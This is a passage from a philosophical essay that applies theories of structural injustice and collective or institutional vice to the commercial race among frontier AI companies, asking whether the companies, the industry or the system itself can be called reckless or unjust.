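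Young defines structural injustice as existing when social processes put large groups of people under "systematic threat of domination or deprivation" while letting others dominate or giving them a wide range of opportunities. Deprivation means losing what one needs to develop and use one's abilities, such as a secure home. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that Young thought the world economy met this definition.

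A landlord who evicted Sandy because he disliked single mothers would wrong her personally, and she could demand that he answer for it. If a government bulldozed her neighbourhood, that too would be the choice of particular people. Young's example was Robert Mugabe's decision to raze shantytowns in Zimbabwe, which *State Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) mentions. In Sandy's actual case, a kinder landlord might rescue her, but the city would still have too few affordable homes, and somebody else would soon be in her position.

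### How people make the structure that constrains them

Structures limit what people can do, but people's actions also sustain them. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because she believes, as many people do, that they are more comfortable than the city. When many people act on that belief, the suburbs get better schools and shops, and some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money. The belief then becomes truer, and suburban homes become harder for Sandy to afford. Past decisions also have lasting physical effects. The highway and rail routes that planners chose decades ago still affect how long her commute takes.

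AI executives are in a similar position, though a far more comfortable one. Each new model leads customers to expect another soon, and rivals have to meet that expectation. A company that has paid for an enormous data centre needs products that will earn the money back. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes many frontier companies as start-ups running at enormous losses and using up their cash very fast. The executives feel this as outside pressure, although their own earlier decisions helped create it.

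The political theorist Maeve McKeown disagrees with Young's claim that structures exist only in what people do. In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), she points out that the landlord's power over Sandy comes from property law, which the state was enforcing before the two of them dealt with each other. His interest in high rents comes with being a landlord, whatever sort of person he is. Similarly, a new chief executive of OpenAI would inherit its investors, contracts and rivals, along with a strong interest in keeping up with those rivals. This supports the claim that the race would continue even if the people running it changed.

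McKeown thinks people can still act against such interests, even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. A landlord, for example, can charge less than the market would bear. Powerful people and organisations also have more "elbow room" than others because they have more resources. A company with a three-month lead and billions in the bank is constrained, but far less than Sandy is.

### From bias and supply chains to the race

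Scholars who apply Young's ideas to AI have mostly written about problems other than the race. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, discuss an algorithm that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It treated past medical spending as a measure of need. Since the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Sharma (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*, looks at the mining and low-paid labour that AI development depends on.

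The closest precedent is *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), in which Branford and Kraft examine the race for high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They argue that this race is a structural injustice to smaller laboratories, marginalised researchers and the users whom the tests represent badly. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) had already described the wider AI race as a systemic risk that called for a structural approach, but a risk is not necessarily an injustice.

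Applying Young's account to the danger of catastrophe therefore extends it. A possible future disaster has to count as the kind of threat she had in mind, and nearly everyone alive as the threatened group. Neither step is obviously wrong, but Young's examples were about people who were already poor, badly housed or badly paid.

### Who is under threat

Sandy is not yet homeless when Young's story ends, so an injustice can exist before the worst has happened. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, another contributor to Browne and McKeown's collection, likewise counts a risk of significant harm as well as actual harm. A critic could therefore argue that the AI race is a structural injustice even if it has not caused a catastrophe.

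It is harder to show that the threat is systematic. Hundreds of thousands of Americans have been through something like Sandy's search, so the danger of homelessness is clearly real. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, and people who think the chance of one is close to zero will deny that the race threatens anyone with deprivation on that scale. People who accept the estimate of 10% or more from some people in the industry will think the race threatens everyone with the loss of everything.

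The charge of domination depends less on the exact probability. As Branford and Kraft explain, Young used "domination" for arrangements that shut people out of decisions about their own lives and so undermine their self-determination. *Digital Domination* (2025) starts from a related idea in republican political thought, that domination means being subject to arbitrary and unaccountable power. On this view, even a kind slave owner dominates his slaves, because he could change his mind at any time and they couldn't stop him.

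Domination can also come from people's positions without anyone making a threat, which is why Gädeke (2021), in *Who Should Fight Domination?*, treats it as a structural injustice. McKeown borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, in which students behave differently because their teacher will grade them. The teacher has this power only because parents, universities and employers take the grades seriously. An AI company likewise relies on investors, customers and governments for its power to set the pace of AI development, and can expose the public to danger without wanting to control anyone.

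AI companies dominate other people through their power to decide how much danger those people will live with. Imposing risks on strangers without asking them is not enough for domination. Every driver does that, but a careful driver does not dominate pedestrians, because most pedestrians also travel by car and voters can change the speed limit. AI companies have written many of the limits on their own conduct and have rewritten them when competition made them inconvenient. If a legislature set strict limits after an open debate and the companies obeyed them, some danger would remain, but the people living with it would have had a say.

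Americans already have some say, since Congress can regulate the companies, though voters who want regulation may have to wait years for it. People in most other countries have much less. A voter in Kenya can't elect a member of Congress, and her government has little leverage over a company in San Francisco. Her exposure to the risk without a say is fairly clearly domination in Young's sense. An American's situation is at most a partial case, and its seriousness depends on how far the companies have used their money to keep voters' preferences out of the law. Branford and Kraft left domination out of their argument because they had no room to document the industry's lobbying, and anyone who wants to argue that the AI race involves domination will need that evidence.

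### Who gains

Executives, employees and investors can make fortunes from the race. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning even as Amodei called for a slower pace, and it had just had two profitable quarters in a row. The companies also gain power, because whoever builds the most capable systems greatly influences how everyone else works and learns.

However, the people endangered by the AI race may also benefit from it. Unlike a landlord who gains at Sandy's expense by raising her rent, a company that speeds up a cure for cancer may save the life of someone it also puts at risk. Young's definition allows for this because it doesn't require that the threatened group gain nothing. Sandy, for example, may enjoy the shopping centres that help make the suburbs expensive. But a patient who benefits from the race still has no say in how much risk to accept for a cure.

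Racing may also leave the companies worse off in expectation, as it does firms in a crowded market in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If the real industry is like that, the race may harm everyone, including the people who run it. This would still be compatible with Young's definition, which requires only that the process let some people dominate or give them wide opportunities, not that it leave them better off overall. A company can have great power over other people in a race it would rather not be in, and its staff can get rich years before any disaster.

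### Whether the companies follow accepted rules

Most of what drives the race is legal and widely admired. Companies raise money, hire talented people and release better products. Young's account allows for some misconduct. She acknowledged that some people in the housing market lie, break the law or act ruthlessly, but thought the housing shortage did not depend on them.

AI developers have bent some rules too. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, had agreed to keep the partnership secret until o3's release. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the benchmark results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". Behaviour like this may intensify the race, but the race doesn't depend on it, because each company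 would still fear falling behind even if they all reported their scores honestly.

A more serious difficulty is that the companies may have helped to keep the rules weak. If Tegmark is right that they spent years stalling regulation, obeying the regulations that were left is a weak defence. A landlord who follows the housing code deserves some credit, but less if he spent the previous decade lobbying to remove its fire safety rules. The race meets the condition that most participants follow accepted rules, but following them excuses the companies less than it excuses Sandy's landlord.

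### A few powerful companies that know the danger

The AI race fits Young's account worst on whether there is an identifiable wrongdoer. No one can say which condominium buyer caused the sale of Sandy's building, and most buyers will never know that she exists. The frontier companies, by contrast, are few and well known, and their leaders have described the danger themselves. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives could make the risks of AI more acute.

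Some critics think Young gave up on blame too quickly, even in her own cases. She held that making people liable for a harm requires showing that it would not have happened, or would have been less bad, without them. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a review essay on her book, objects with an example in which Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house. The fires join and burn it down. Both women are liable, even though the house would have burned down if only one of them had lit a fire. By the same reasoning, an AI company can't escape blame for a disaster just by saying that a rival would have caused it anyway. The example has less force against a company that says its presence makes a disaster less likely, since neither Alice nor Helen can claim to have made Tony's house safer.

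Jude Browne defends Young's account by making it stricter. In her chapter of the collection, she proposes that untraceability could be a defining feature of structural injustice. On this view, a harm that we can trace to particular people, even a large number of them, is an ordinary matter of fault. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni had argued against Young using a case in which fifty million people's light switches are wired to a torture machine, so that each person who turns on a light adds imperceptibly to a man's pain. Browne replies that this isn't a structural injustice, because we know exactly who is connected to the machine.

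If the contributions of fifty million people with light switches can be traced, so can those of a handful of AI companies. On Browne's definition, the companies' decisions to train and release dangerous models are therefore mostly a matter for ordinary blame, if they are wrong at all. The contributions of everyone else remain structural, such as those of the customer who pays for the newest model or the teacher whose pension fund owns shares in its maker. These people help to keep up the pressure, but nobody could work out which part of it came from whom.

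Browne also thinks that an injustice can move from one category to the other. Fifty years ago people could not have traced climate change to their own emissions. Scientists later made the connection, and moral and legal duties followed. AI may have moved between the categories much faster. A researcher who published a training method in 2015 could hardly have known how it would affect competition a decade later, but a company that publishes reports on the risks of its own models knows a good deal about what it is contributing to. Browne notes that the reverse can happen when people hand over decisions to neural networks they can't interpret. It may become harder again to say who did what as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

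### Pure, avoidable or deliberate

Unlike Browne, McKeown calls an injustice structural even when identifiable, powerful agents could remedy it. She divides structural injustices into three types, according to whether people can foresee them, whether anyone can remedy them, and whether powerful agents deliberately perpetuate them.

| Type | What makes an injustice this type | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|
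| Pure | Nobody intends it or can foresee it, and no agent is able to remedy it | Possibly climate change |
| Avoidable | People can foresee it, and agents who are able to remedy it fail to do so | Lack of affordable housing |
| Deliberate | Powerful agents who could remedy it keep it going because they benefit | Sweatshop labour |

McKeown classes Sandy's predicament as avoidable, because governments know about the housing shortage and have ways to reduce it. She cites the sociologist Matthew Desmond, who describes a programme in the South Bronx that gave families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 and prevented eviction in 86% of cases.

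The race among American companies is avoidable in the same sense. Its dangers are foreseeable, since people in the industry have predicted them for years. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote in November that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. No company can end the race alone, but the US government could do a great deal to slow it.

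One proposal would make frontier companies carry insurance against catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers would then require minimum safety measures because, unlike the competing companies, they don't have to choose between safety research and product research. Whether or not this scheme would work, governments have other options to try.

The race between the United States and China is harder to classify. It is foreseeable, which should rule out pure structural injustice, but neither government can end it alone. Climate change is foreseeable too, yet McKeown considers it a possible pure case because stopping it may require everyone to help build a different economic system. Two governments that can negotiate with each other face a much easier task, so the international race is probably avoidable as well.

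A more serious charge would be that companies deliberately keep the race going. McKeown's model case is the clothing industry, where multinational companies lobby to keep labour cheap because cheap labour raises their profits. AI companies profit from being free to move fast rather than from the public's danger itself, and would presumably be glad to move just as fast without endangering anyone.

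A company can be indifferent to the danger and still work to preserve the conditions that create it, for instance by lobbying against a limit that would bind its rivals as well as itself. McKeown thinks such efforts may deserve blame even when they fail. The companies' calls in 2026 for a slower pace count against a charge of deliberate injustice, though a company that made such a call while its lobbyists fought the resulting bill would have no defence. The charge has to be made against each company separately, based on its lobbying.

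Calling the race avoidable affects who can be blamed for it. Young thought that everyone who takes part in a structural injustice shares a responsibility to help change it, even if they are not at fault. McKeown holds that those with the power to remedy an injustice are morally responsible if they fail to use it. In the AI race, this applies to governments as well as companies.

### The government's part in the competition

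Young said little about the laws behind Sandy's troubles. A post on the Blog of the APA examines the role of such laws through the story of Toni, a care worker who takes jobs through an employment agency. Some employment and welfare rules exclude her because she is an agency worker, and under others she would lose her benefits if she looked for something better. These rules trap Toni in poverty, although they appear legitimate because they are meant to make the labour market flexible and encourage people to work. The post therefore calls her situation a "state-mediated" structural injustice.

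Governments influence the AI race in similar ways. Antitrust law legitimately aims to protect customers, but it also discourages AI companies from agreeing to slow down. Governments are also important customers. When the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models because of the company's limits on military use, other suppliers could see that such limits might lose them business. Decisions like these can speed up the race even if officials don't intend them to.

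Much of the government's contribution consists of laws it has not passed. This makes it harder to trace than the rules that trapped Toni, because a specific clause excluded her but none requires AI companies to hurry. Even so, Karpf is right that the future of AI is not inevitable and that regulation helps determine which uses of a technology are profitable. A legislature that knows about a danger and leaves the incentives unchanged has made a choice, even without holding a vote.

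### Whether the critic needs to speak of vice

Young judges a structure by the position it puts people in, so she doesn't need to attribute a character to it. If a few companies decide how much danger everyone else must live with, and governments could change this but don't, her account gives good reason to call the arrangement unjust. Someone who only wants to reform the industry may not need to say anything more.

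But this kind of injustice is different from recklessness. Suppose that every adult in the world, fully informed, voted to let the companies race. Nobody could then complain of having had no say, but the risk might still be far too high to justify, especially for children and future generations. Now suppose that a single company with no rivals built superintelligence slowly and carefully, but answered to nobody. It would not be reckless, but it would have more unaccountable power than any organisation in history. To show that the industry is also reckless, a critic has to examine how it responds to dangers it knows about, and explain how an industry, as opposed to its companies, can know about or respond to anything.

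## Can a group of companies have a vice?

Philosophers who write about group vices usually have single organisations in mind, and the argument that a group can have a vice is strongest for these. In 1999 an official inquiry into the London police's handling of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found the force "institutionally racist". The head of the force had feared that people would take the phrase to mean that most officers went about their daily lives with racism in their minds. The inquiry used it to mean a collective failure to serve people properly because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin. Such a failure could persist whatever most officers privately thought. Fricker (2010), in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, uses the inquiry's finding to ask whether a group can have a vice that most of its members lack. If it can, an AI company full of conscientious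 people might still be reckless, and perhaps so might a group of such companies.

### When a group differs from its members

On the summative view, a group has a trait if and only if all or most of its members have it. Sometimes people mean only this, as when they say that buyers of Swedish cars are safety-conscious as a group. But the view fails as a general account, because a group can have a trait that most of its members lack, and most members can have a trait without the group having it.

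A group can have a trait that none of its members has. Fricker imagines an appointments committee at an institution with thorough procedures for promoting equal opportunities. Privately, none of the members cares much about equal opportunities, and they are a little sceptical of the laborious rules. But they go along with the rules in the right spirit, and the committee reliably gives candidates an equal chance. She thinks it would be churlish to deny that the committee has a virtue.

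A group can also lack a trait that every member has. In an example from the philosopher Reza Lahroodi, the members of a church committee are all open-minded about gay rights in private. At meetings they worry about how the others or the church authorities will react, so the committee dismisses progressive ideas without discussing them.

A defender of the summative view can reply that we should look at how people behave in the meeting, where the church members are closed-minded, if only for an hour. Fricker accepts that this reply has some force, but answers that some attitudes belong to a role. For example, a resident who can never park on Thursdays because of the local drama society might be glad to see it close. If she also sits on its committee, she is committed in that role to helping it survive. We can't describe that commitment without mentioning the society, so it can't be a sum of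 the members' private attitudes.

This refutes the simplest summative view, but it still attributes the trait to individuals, even if they have it only at work. Collins argues in *Corporate Vice* that a company can have a vice that none of its staff have, even at work.

### Committing to a vice together

Fricker builds her account on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of a joint commitment. If two people agree to go for a walk and one jumps on a passing bus, the other is entitled to an explanation. For Fricker, a group has a vice when its members jointly commit to a bad motive, each knowing that the others are doing so, and the group then reliably acts on it. One of her examples is a research team determined to present its findings as proven, even if it has to falsify the evidence. She also allows for vices of poor performance. A night watch that plays cards and nods off instead of committing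 to stay alert is negligent, whatever its motives.

Not every member has to be enthusiastic. Fricker calls those who merely go along with the others "passengers", and they are still part of the commitment. A "stowaway" belongs to the organisation but refuses to go along, and so escapes the collective blame. An example is a police officer who won't join in with colleagues' racist jokes.

By this test, the leaders of an AI company would share the vice of recklessness if they had agreed to put release dates before safety tests and reliably acted on that agreement. Some of them could privately regret the agreement and still share the vice. An engineer at the company who refused to skip the tests would not share it.

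### Vices that nobody chose

Baddorf and McKay (2024), in *A Theory of Collective Virtue*, object that requiring joint commitment leaves out too many cases. They borrow Kendy Hess's example of ACME, a manufacturer whose employees all care about the environment. One employee asks for proposals for a new production line, and another picks one and trims its cost. Others then change its chemicals, improve its efficiency and materials handling, make it safer for workers and cut its cost further. Each change is sensible, but the finished line pollutes a river. Nobody committed to harming the river, but ACME is still careless, because its way of making decisions gives nobody the chance to notice such an effect.

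Baddorf and McKay reject the objection that this was just bad luck because changing one thing could have saved the river. They reply that drivers can be careless even if they get home safely from most trips.

They then reverse the example, so the staff don't care about the environment but follow a company policy of checking for pollution. They say joint commitment can't explain this company's virtue. That is less convincing, because Fricker could call the staff passengers, like the members of her appointments committee. The original ACME is harder for her to explain. She could compare its staff to the negligent night watch, but ACME's staff were all doing their jobs properly. Collins adds that joint commitments are extremely rare in large companies, where many workers feel alienated.

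Baddorf and McKay propose a different test. A group has a vice if it has a fairly broad and stable disposition that works like a person's vice and is directed at the same things. The group needs something that can stand in for attitudes, as a government's official position on immigration stands in for a belief, but it doesn't need a mind. They apply the test only to organised groups that can survive the loss of some members, such as BP, the French government or even an informal chess club, and not to two people going to the shops together.

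Collins gives an example of three employees, one forgetful at work, one miserly and one selfish. Together with the company's procedures, their faults can make the company callous, although none of the three is callous. At an AI company, the forgetful employee might fail to pass on a worrying test result, the miserly one might refuse to pay for a second test, and the selfish one might keep quiet to protect a promotion. Other combinations of faults could have had the same effect, so Collins doesn't identify the company's callousness with any one combination.

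Collins finds a company's character in its structure, procedures, emotions and ethos, which includes unwritten norms. A norm of overwork, for instance, can survive even if everyone dislikes it, because each person believes that the others follow it and expect it. She accepts that when enough of the staff share a trait at work, the company will often have that trait as a result. But she claims that corporate vice sometimes can't be reduced to the vices of staff.

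On her account, a trait is a vice only if it also works against the human good that this kind of company serves. A casino serves play, and it becomes vicious when it fosters addiction. A company can't set this standard by declaring its own purpose, because it could then hardly fail to meet it. It is hard to say which good an AI company serves. Knowledge and health are both candidates, but habits that risked a global catastrophe would work against either.

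### Why a new policy does not change a company's character

de Rooij (2022), in *Group Character*, thinks joint commitment makes virtue and vice too easy to acquire. He imagines a tobacco company whose executives have spent decades misleading the public about smoking. On the advice of a PR firm, they rename it Honest Tobacco and jointly commit it to honesty for its own sake, though each of them privately agrees only for the money. If the company reliably carries out the commitment, de Rooij argues, it counts as honest on Fricker's account from the first day. The executives could also drop the commitment as soon as they all wanted to. Fricker does say that a green business which abandons its values whenever they threaten its profits was never truly green. De Rooij replies that a joint commitment can't supply the stability she wants.

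He looks instead at how the organisation works. The organisation's trait must be stable enough to survive pressure, perhaps because a charter, an oversight board or a bonus scheme protects it. The organisation itself must act for good or bad reasons, or be at fault for failing to act on good ones. To deserve the deep praise or blame that goes with character, it must also have developed the trait over time through its routines. Enron started with thorough ethics codes, but each norm its employees broke made the next one easier to break, until fraud was part of how the company worked.

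This account suits AI companies well, because they often announce safety policies and later revise them. A new policy is little evidence of a company's character until the company has given something up to follow it. If a company loosened its rules whenever a rival got ahead, that stable habit would be better evidence of its character than its changing rules. A chief executive's public worries are even weaker evidence. As Collins says of arrogance, a boss's character may suggest what the company is like, but it doesn't give the company its character.

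A critic can therefore call an AI company reckless without calling its employees reckless. Hubinger may be right that Anthropic is trying its best, if that means the people there are trying their best, but the company could still have a vice.

### Whether the industry is an agent

These accounts mostly concern groups organised enough to act. De Rooij adopts three conditions for being an agent from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent represents how things are, has motives about how they should be, and can act on those motives in light of what it represents. Even a thermostat minimally meets these conditions, since it registers a room's temperature, has a target and can turn on the heating. A company meets them through its analysts, managers and staff.

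The AI industry has no comparable way of forming a view about how dangerous AI is. Counting the companies' opinions isn't a reliable way to work out the industry's view either. An example adapted from *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) shows this. Suppose three companies vote on whether AI is very dangerous and whether slowing down would help.

| | Is AI very dangerous? | Would slowing down help? | Are both true? |
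|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Yes | No | No |
| Company B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each claim separately but rejects the two together. If these were three directors of one company, they would have to reconsider one of the votes before the company could act sensibly. The AI industry has no meeting where anyone would have to resolve the inconsistency.

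The industry has no shared motive either. The companies have similar aims, but each wants to be ahead of the others, so they can't all succeed. Runners in a race all want to win, but that doesn't give them a goal as a group.

Pettit describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They act together, but they are not a group agent, because they are not organised in a way that determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A group agent can pursue its goals in many situations, and its members accept its right to direct them. Anthropic's employees accept that their managers can assign them work, but OpenAI accepts no such direction from Google. The industry is even less unified than the people on the beach, who shared the goal of saving the child and a plan for doing it.

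The AI industry does seem to pursue a goal, but on Pettit's account that doesn't make it a group agent. The industry keeps producing more capable AI, and if one company closed, others would hire its researchers and carry on. Pettit accepts that an ant colony can act like a single agent without anyone in charge, and he considers whether people could form an agent as a flock of birds might, with each bird heading for food and staying close to its neighbours. AI companies likewise head for revenue and stay close to their rivals. But Pettit assumes that people belong to a group agent only if they knowingly play a part in it, because we hold people responsible for what they do.

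A critic could challenge that assumption, which depends more on how we think about responsibility than on how flocks work. But winning the argument would not help the critic much, because an industry that was an agent only in this sense would be more like a thermostat than a company. It could not consider a reason to slow down and then disregard it, as a reckless agent does.

### Testing the industry for vice

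On Fricker's account, the AI industry doesn't have a vice, because the companies haven't jointly committed to racing, even though each knows that the others are doing it too. When Anthropic delayed its pretraining in November, no rival could complain that it had broken an agreement, and its rivals had reason to be pleased. A secret cartel formed to skip safety tests would have a vice on this account, because its members could demand an explanation from any company that started testing.

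The industry is also unlike her negligent night watch. If four neighbours all sleep through a burglary, they can't be a negligent night watch, because they never formed one. Perhaps they should have, but then each neighbour is at fault for not helping to set it up.

Fricker discusses groups whose traits emerge without anyone intending them. The members of a debating society might all be prejudiced, but in opposite directions, so their debates are neutral. She says such groups have only "shadow versions" of virtues and vices, which don't carry the usual praise or blame. The AI race could be the reverse, with each company as careful as its rivals allow but the companies reckless as a group. On her account, that recklessness would be only a shadow version of a vice.

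Part of her reason is that the society's neutrality is an accident. Baddorf and McKay answer that such results need not be accidental. A legal system might reliably choose juries whose biases cancel out, and the fairness of the verdicts would then show a real virtue, possibly one that belongs to the legal system and not to any jury. The AI race may not be an accident either. If competition keeps producing the same haste whoever is in charge, the industry's behaviour is stable enough to count as a trait. But nobody has the kind of authority over the AI industry that officials in a legal system have over how juries are chosen.

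On Collins's account, a corporation's character includes its norms, its lines of authority and its ways of making decisions. The AI industry has norms too, such as the expectation of frequent releases, which researchers can carry from one company to another when they change jobs. People may follow these norms reluctantly because they think everyone else does, and Collins thinks a norm like this can be vicious even if the people who follow it are not. But the industry has no lines of authority between companies, so a bad norm could help explain how each company behaves without being part of the industry's character.

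The AI industry comes closest to passing the test in *Collective Virtue* (Byerly and Byerly, 2016). A group has a virtue, under this test, to the extent that its members, in their role as members, tend to behave in the ways typical of that virtue. They don't need to make a joint commitment. If the same goes for vice, the AI industry is reckless to the extent that its companies, as competitors, tend to act recklessly. But then the companies are reckless too, at least when they compete, so the test doesn't support the idea that the industry could be reckless when no company is.

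Byerly and Byerly also consider a version that mentions only the group's own dispositions, which would suit the argument about the AI industry better. However, their examples are groups such as research teams and church committees, and these do not show that competitors with no common organisation can have dispositions in the same sense.

### What would make the industry more like an agent

A trade association would not by itself make the industry a group agent. The association could be one, with a board, a budget and positions on legislation, and it could have its own vices, such as dishonesty in lobbying. But the industry would act through the association only if the companies let it direct them on the matter in question, for example by deciding when each could start a training run.

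A shared standards organisation could come closer to being an agent, because it could reach judgements that no single company controlled, such as that a model had failed a safety test. It would need to keep those judgements consistent. Pettit suggests that a group's members vote on each question, check the result against their earlier votes and, if they conflict, discuss which vote to give up. The companies would also have to treat the judgements as binding. Byerly and Byerly count self-regulation, in which a group enforces its own standards on its members, as a virtue that only groups can have. An industry with that virtue would be close to being an agent.

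A signed accord could create a joint commitment without creating an agent. If the companies promised one another to stay below some limit, each could demand an explanation from any company that exceeded it. A voluntary pledge such as the White House Accord of September 2026 does this only if the companies made it to one another as well as to the government. Even then, an accord that covered one danger and gave nobody the authority to deal with the next would leave the companies in the same position as the people on the beach. The companies could also abandon the accord together, as the executives of Honest Tobacco could abandon honesty.

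Becoming an agent would make the industry capable of vice as well as virtue. If a joint council had the power to slow every company down and voted against doing so despite strong evidence of danger, critics could call the industry reckless in much the same sense as a company. At present they can't, because the companies have not organised themselves, which looks like a convenient way to avoid blame. A company that resists joint control for that reason may well deserve blame, but the fault is the company's and doesn't make the industry an agent.

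Critics can therefore use these accounts to accuse a frontier AI company of recklessness, but not the field of competing companies as a whole. Premise 4, that a system which stably behaves like this has the vice of recklessness, needs a separate argument that something can have a vice without being able to decide anything, because a comparison with corporate vice can't support the premise. Fricker would resist such an argument, since she denies that even an institution's procedures can literally have vices apart from the people who carry them out.

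## Can a system that is not an agent have a vice?

People already apply some moral words to systems that nobody thinks are agents. In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, Miranda Fricker imagines a juror who says after a contentious trial that the jury was fair-minded. The juror may mean that enough of the jurors were fair-minded people, or that the jury was fair-minded as a body. If she adds that the jury is a just system, she is talking about trial by jury, a set of procedures that outlasts any particular jury. That last remark can be true without a group mind, because procedures don't have minds.

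Premise 4 therefore depends on whether "reckless" can describe a system, as "just" can, or only an agent, as "fair-minded" does. John Rawls called justice the first virtue of social institutions without supposing that institutions think. A system can be just if it gives people what they are due, whatever anyone intends. But being reckless involves knowing about a danger and going ahead anyway, and a procedure cannot have that knowledge.

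Fricker thinks that words for vices don't literally apply to a system that is not an agent. Suppose a child protection service has no way of passing on a case when a social worker falls ill or leaves. We would naturally call the service negligent, even if everyone in it was conscientious. Fricker replies that we can't mean this literally of the procedures without the people who carry them out, because procedures have no will and can't earn praise or blame. She also thinks that well-designed procedures must encourage virtue and discourage vice, so there is plenty to criticise in bad ones. Whether that criticism can include the word "vice" depends on what makes something a vice.

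### Five cases to test the answers

A hurricane that flattens a town does not seem to have a vice, and neither does a ring road that fills up every weekday because each driver picks the quickest route. Any definition of vice that covers either one is probably too broad.

A bank run is a less clear case. A bank lends out most of what its customers deposit, so it can't repay them all at once. When customers hear that others are withdrawing their money, the sensible choice for each of them is to withdraw too, and together these withdrawals can make a sound bank fail within days.

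The strongest candidate for a non-agent with a vice is a sport in which everyone has to dope. Suppose a drug damages the heart but improves performance so much that no clean athlete can win, and the tests for it are easy to beat. Most athletes would prefer a clean sport, but they all take the drug. A definition of vice that covers only the faults of the people in this sport, and not the sport itself, is probably too narrow. The AI race is the fifth case.

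### Judging a system by its results

The simplest answer is that a system has a vice if it reliably produces bad outcomes. Julia Driver defends a similar view of people in *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), which defines a virtue as a character trait that systematically has good consequences, whatever the person's motives. Applying this view to systems requires assuming that results, not motives, make a trait a vice, and that systems can have stable tendencies to produce certain results. The second assumption is hard to deny.

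The word "reliably" rules out single events, such as one hurricane or one bank run. But hurricanes return to the same coasts, and a climate that destroys homes every few years is not cruel. A defender could limit the definition to social systems, which would exclude the weather. But results can't justify that limit, because a flood and a bad housing policy can leave the same people homeless.

Rush hour would still count as vicious, since it wastes thousands of hours every day, and so would a banking system that had a run every decade. Planners have good reasons to dislike both, but we learn very little about rush hour or the doped sport by describing them with the same word.

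The AI race raises another difficulty, because it has not caused a catastrophe. Driver judges a trait by its actual consequences. By that standard, a race that carried a 20% risk of disaster but ended without one might not be vicious at all, and nobody could know until it was over. It makes more sense to judge the race by its expected consequences. But then calling it vicious means only that its expected harms outweigh its expected benefits.

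### Systems that teach people to be bad

Catholic theologians came to the idea of a vicious structure by asking why it can be so hard to act well. In 1968 the bishops of Latin America, meeting at Medellín, Colombia, condemned the "sinful situation" on their continent, meaning the unjust structures behind its poverty. In 1987 Pope John Paul II wrote of "structures of sin". He thought individual sins build up into institutions and customs, which then influence what other people do.

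*Structures of Virtue and Vice* (Daly, 2010) traces this history and proposes the word "vice" instead of "sin", because a sin is usually an act, while many of the structures of sin that theologians had listed, such as materialism, selfishness and shortsightedness, are traits.

Daly defines structures of vice as consistently working against the human good and the common good, and as habits that people acquire from their society and that lead them to act badly. The first part of the definition is close to judging structures by their results. To explain how people acquire these habits, Daly borrows three steps from the sociologist Peter Berger. People create a practice, the practice becomes an external fact they have to deal with, and they absorb it until it is second nature. In a racist society, for example, people may believe in good conscience that racism is right.

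*What Is a Sinful Social Structure?* (Finn, 2016) defines a social structure as a system of relations among social positions. It suggests that a structure influences people without force, through their own free choices, by changing the options they face. Public Discourse (2019) explains that, on Finn's view, each position comes with its own restrictions, opportunities and incentives.

Under a second definition, a system is vicious if it trains people in vice and rewards them for it. The premises are that something can be vicious because of how it affects people's characters, and that some systems reliably make people's characters worse.

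The definition handles most of the cases well. A hurricane doesn't train anyone. A bank run rewards quickness, which is closer to prudence than to vice. Rush hour may reward drivers who cut in, but only slightly. The doped sport, however, teaches newcomers to lie to testers and to distrust anyone who refuses the drug. It closely fits the description of structures of sin in a Vatican document that Daly quotes, which calls them places where the habits are perverse and newcomers need heroism to avoid acquiring them.

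One problem is that nearly any competition rewards some vice. School exams reward students who cheat without getting caught, but this doesn't make exams vicious. The definition needs some measure of how much a system rewards vice compared with honest effort.

It also misses dangers that don't change people's characters. Suppose the AI companies employed only virtuous people, and competition made them hurry without making them worse people. The public would face the same risk, but on this account the industry would have no vice.

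The evidence about real AI companies is mixed. Their staff can learn to treat a rival's haste as a reason for their own, and the replacement argument gives them a flattering excuse they can reuse for the next model. But many people in the industry resist. Coxon resigned over the race, more than 1,200 employees asked for ways to slow it down, and Amodei says that responsible practices attract recruits. Finding out which influence is stronger would require following employees for several years to see whether they became willing to accept greater risks.

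### Rules that serve the wrong end

In *On corrupt institutions*, Mitchell (2024) looks for a system's faults in its rules. On his account, an official is corrupt when private gain improperly motivates how she uses her powers, and an institution is corrupt when private gain improperly keeps its rules in force. Mitchell uses "motivation" to mean whatever explains why a rule stays in force, so a rule can have a motivation without having thoughts or wishes.

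Mitchell's best example is a committee that sets the pay of members of parliament. At first, an independent procedure chooses some of the committee's members. Then a few people bypass the procedure and get seats because they have promised to support higher pay. This becomes routine, and finally the members of parliament change the rules so they can choose the committee themselves. Nobody is breaking the rules any more, but he thinks the corruption has certainly not decreased. The new rules are improper because they were shaped by private gain and so serve the committee's declared purpose badly.

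Mitchell briefly applies the same idea to racism and sexism, arguing that discriminatory rules can make an institution itself racist or sexist. One could extend the idea to vices in general and call a system vicious if its rules serve a bad end. This extension assumes that whatever keeps a rule in force is enough like a person's motive for the same moral words to apply.

A hurricane has no rules, and traffic rules exist to keep people moving safely. A bank run depends partly on the rule that banks pay customers in the order they ask, but that rule doesn't exist to make anyone rich. If bankers had lobbied for smaller reserves to raise their profits, the banking system might be corrupt.

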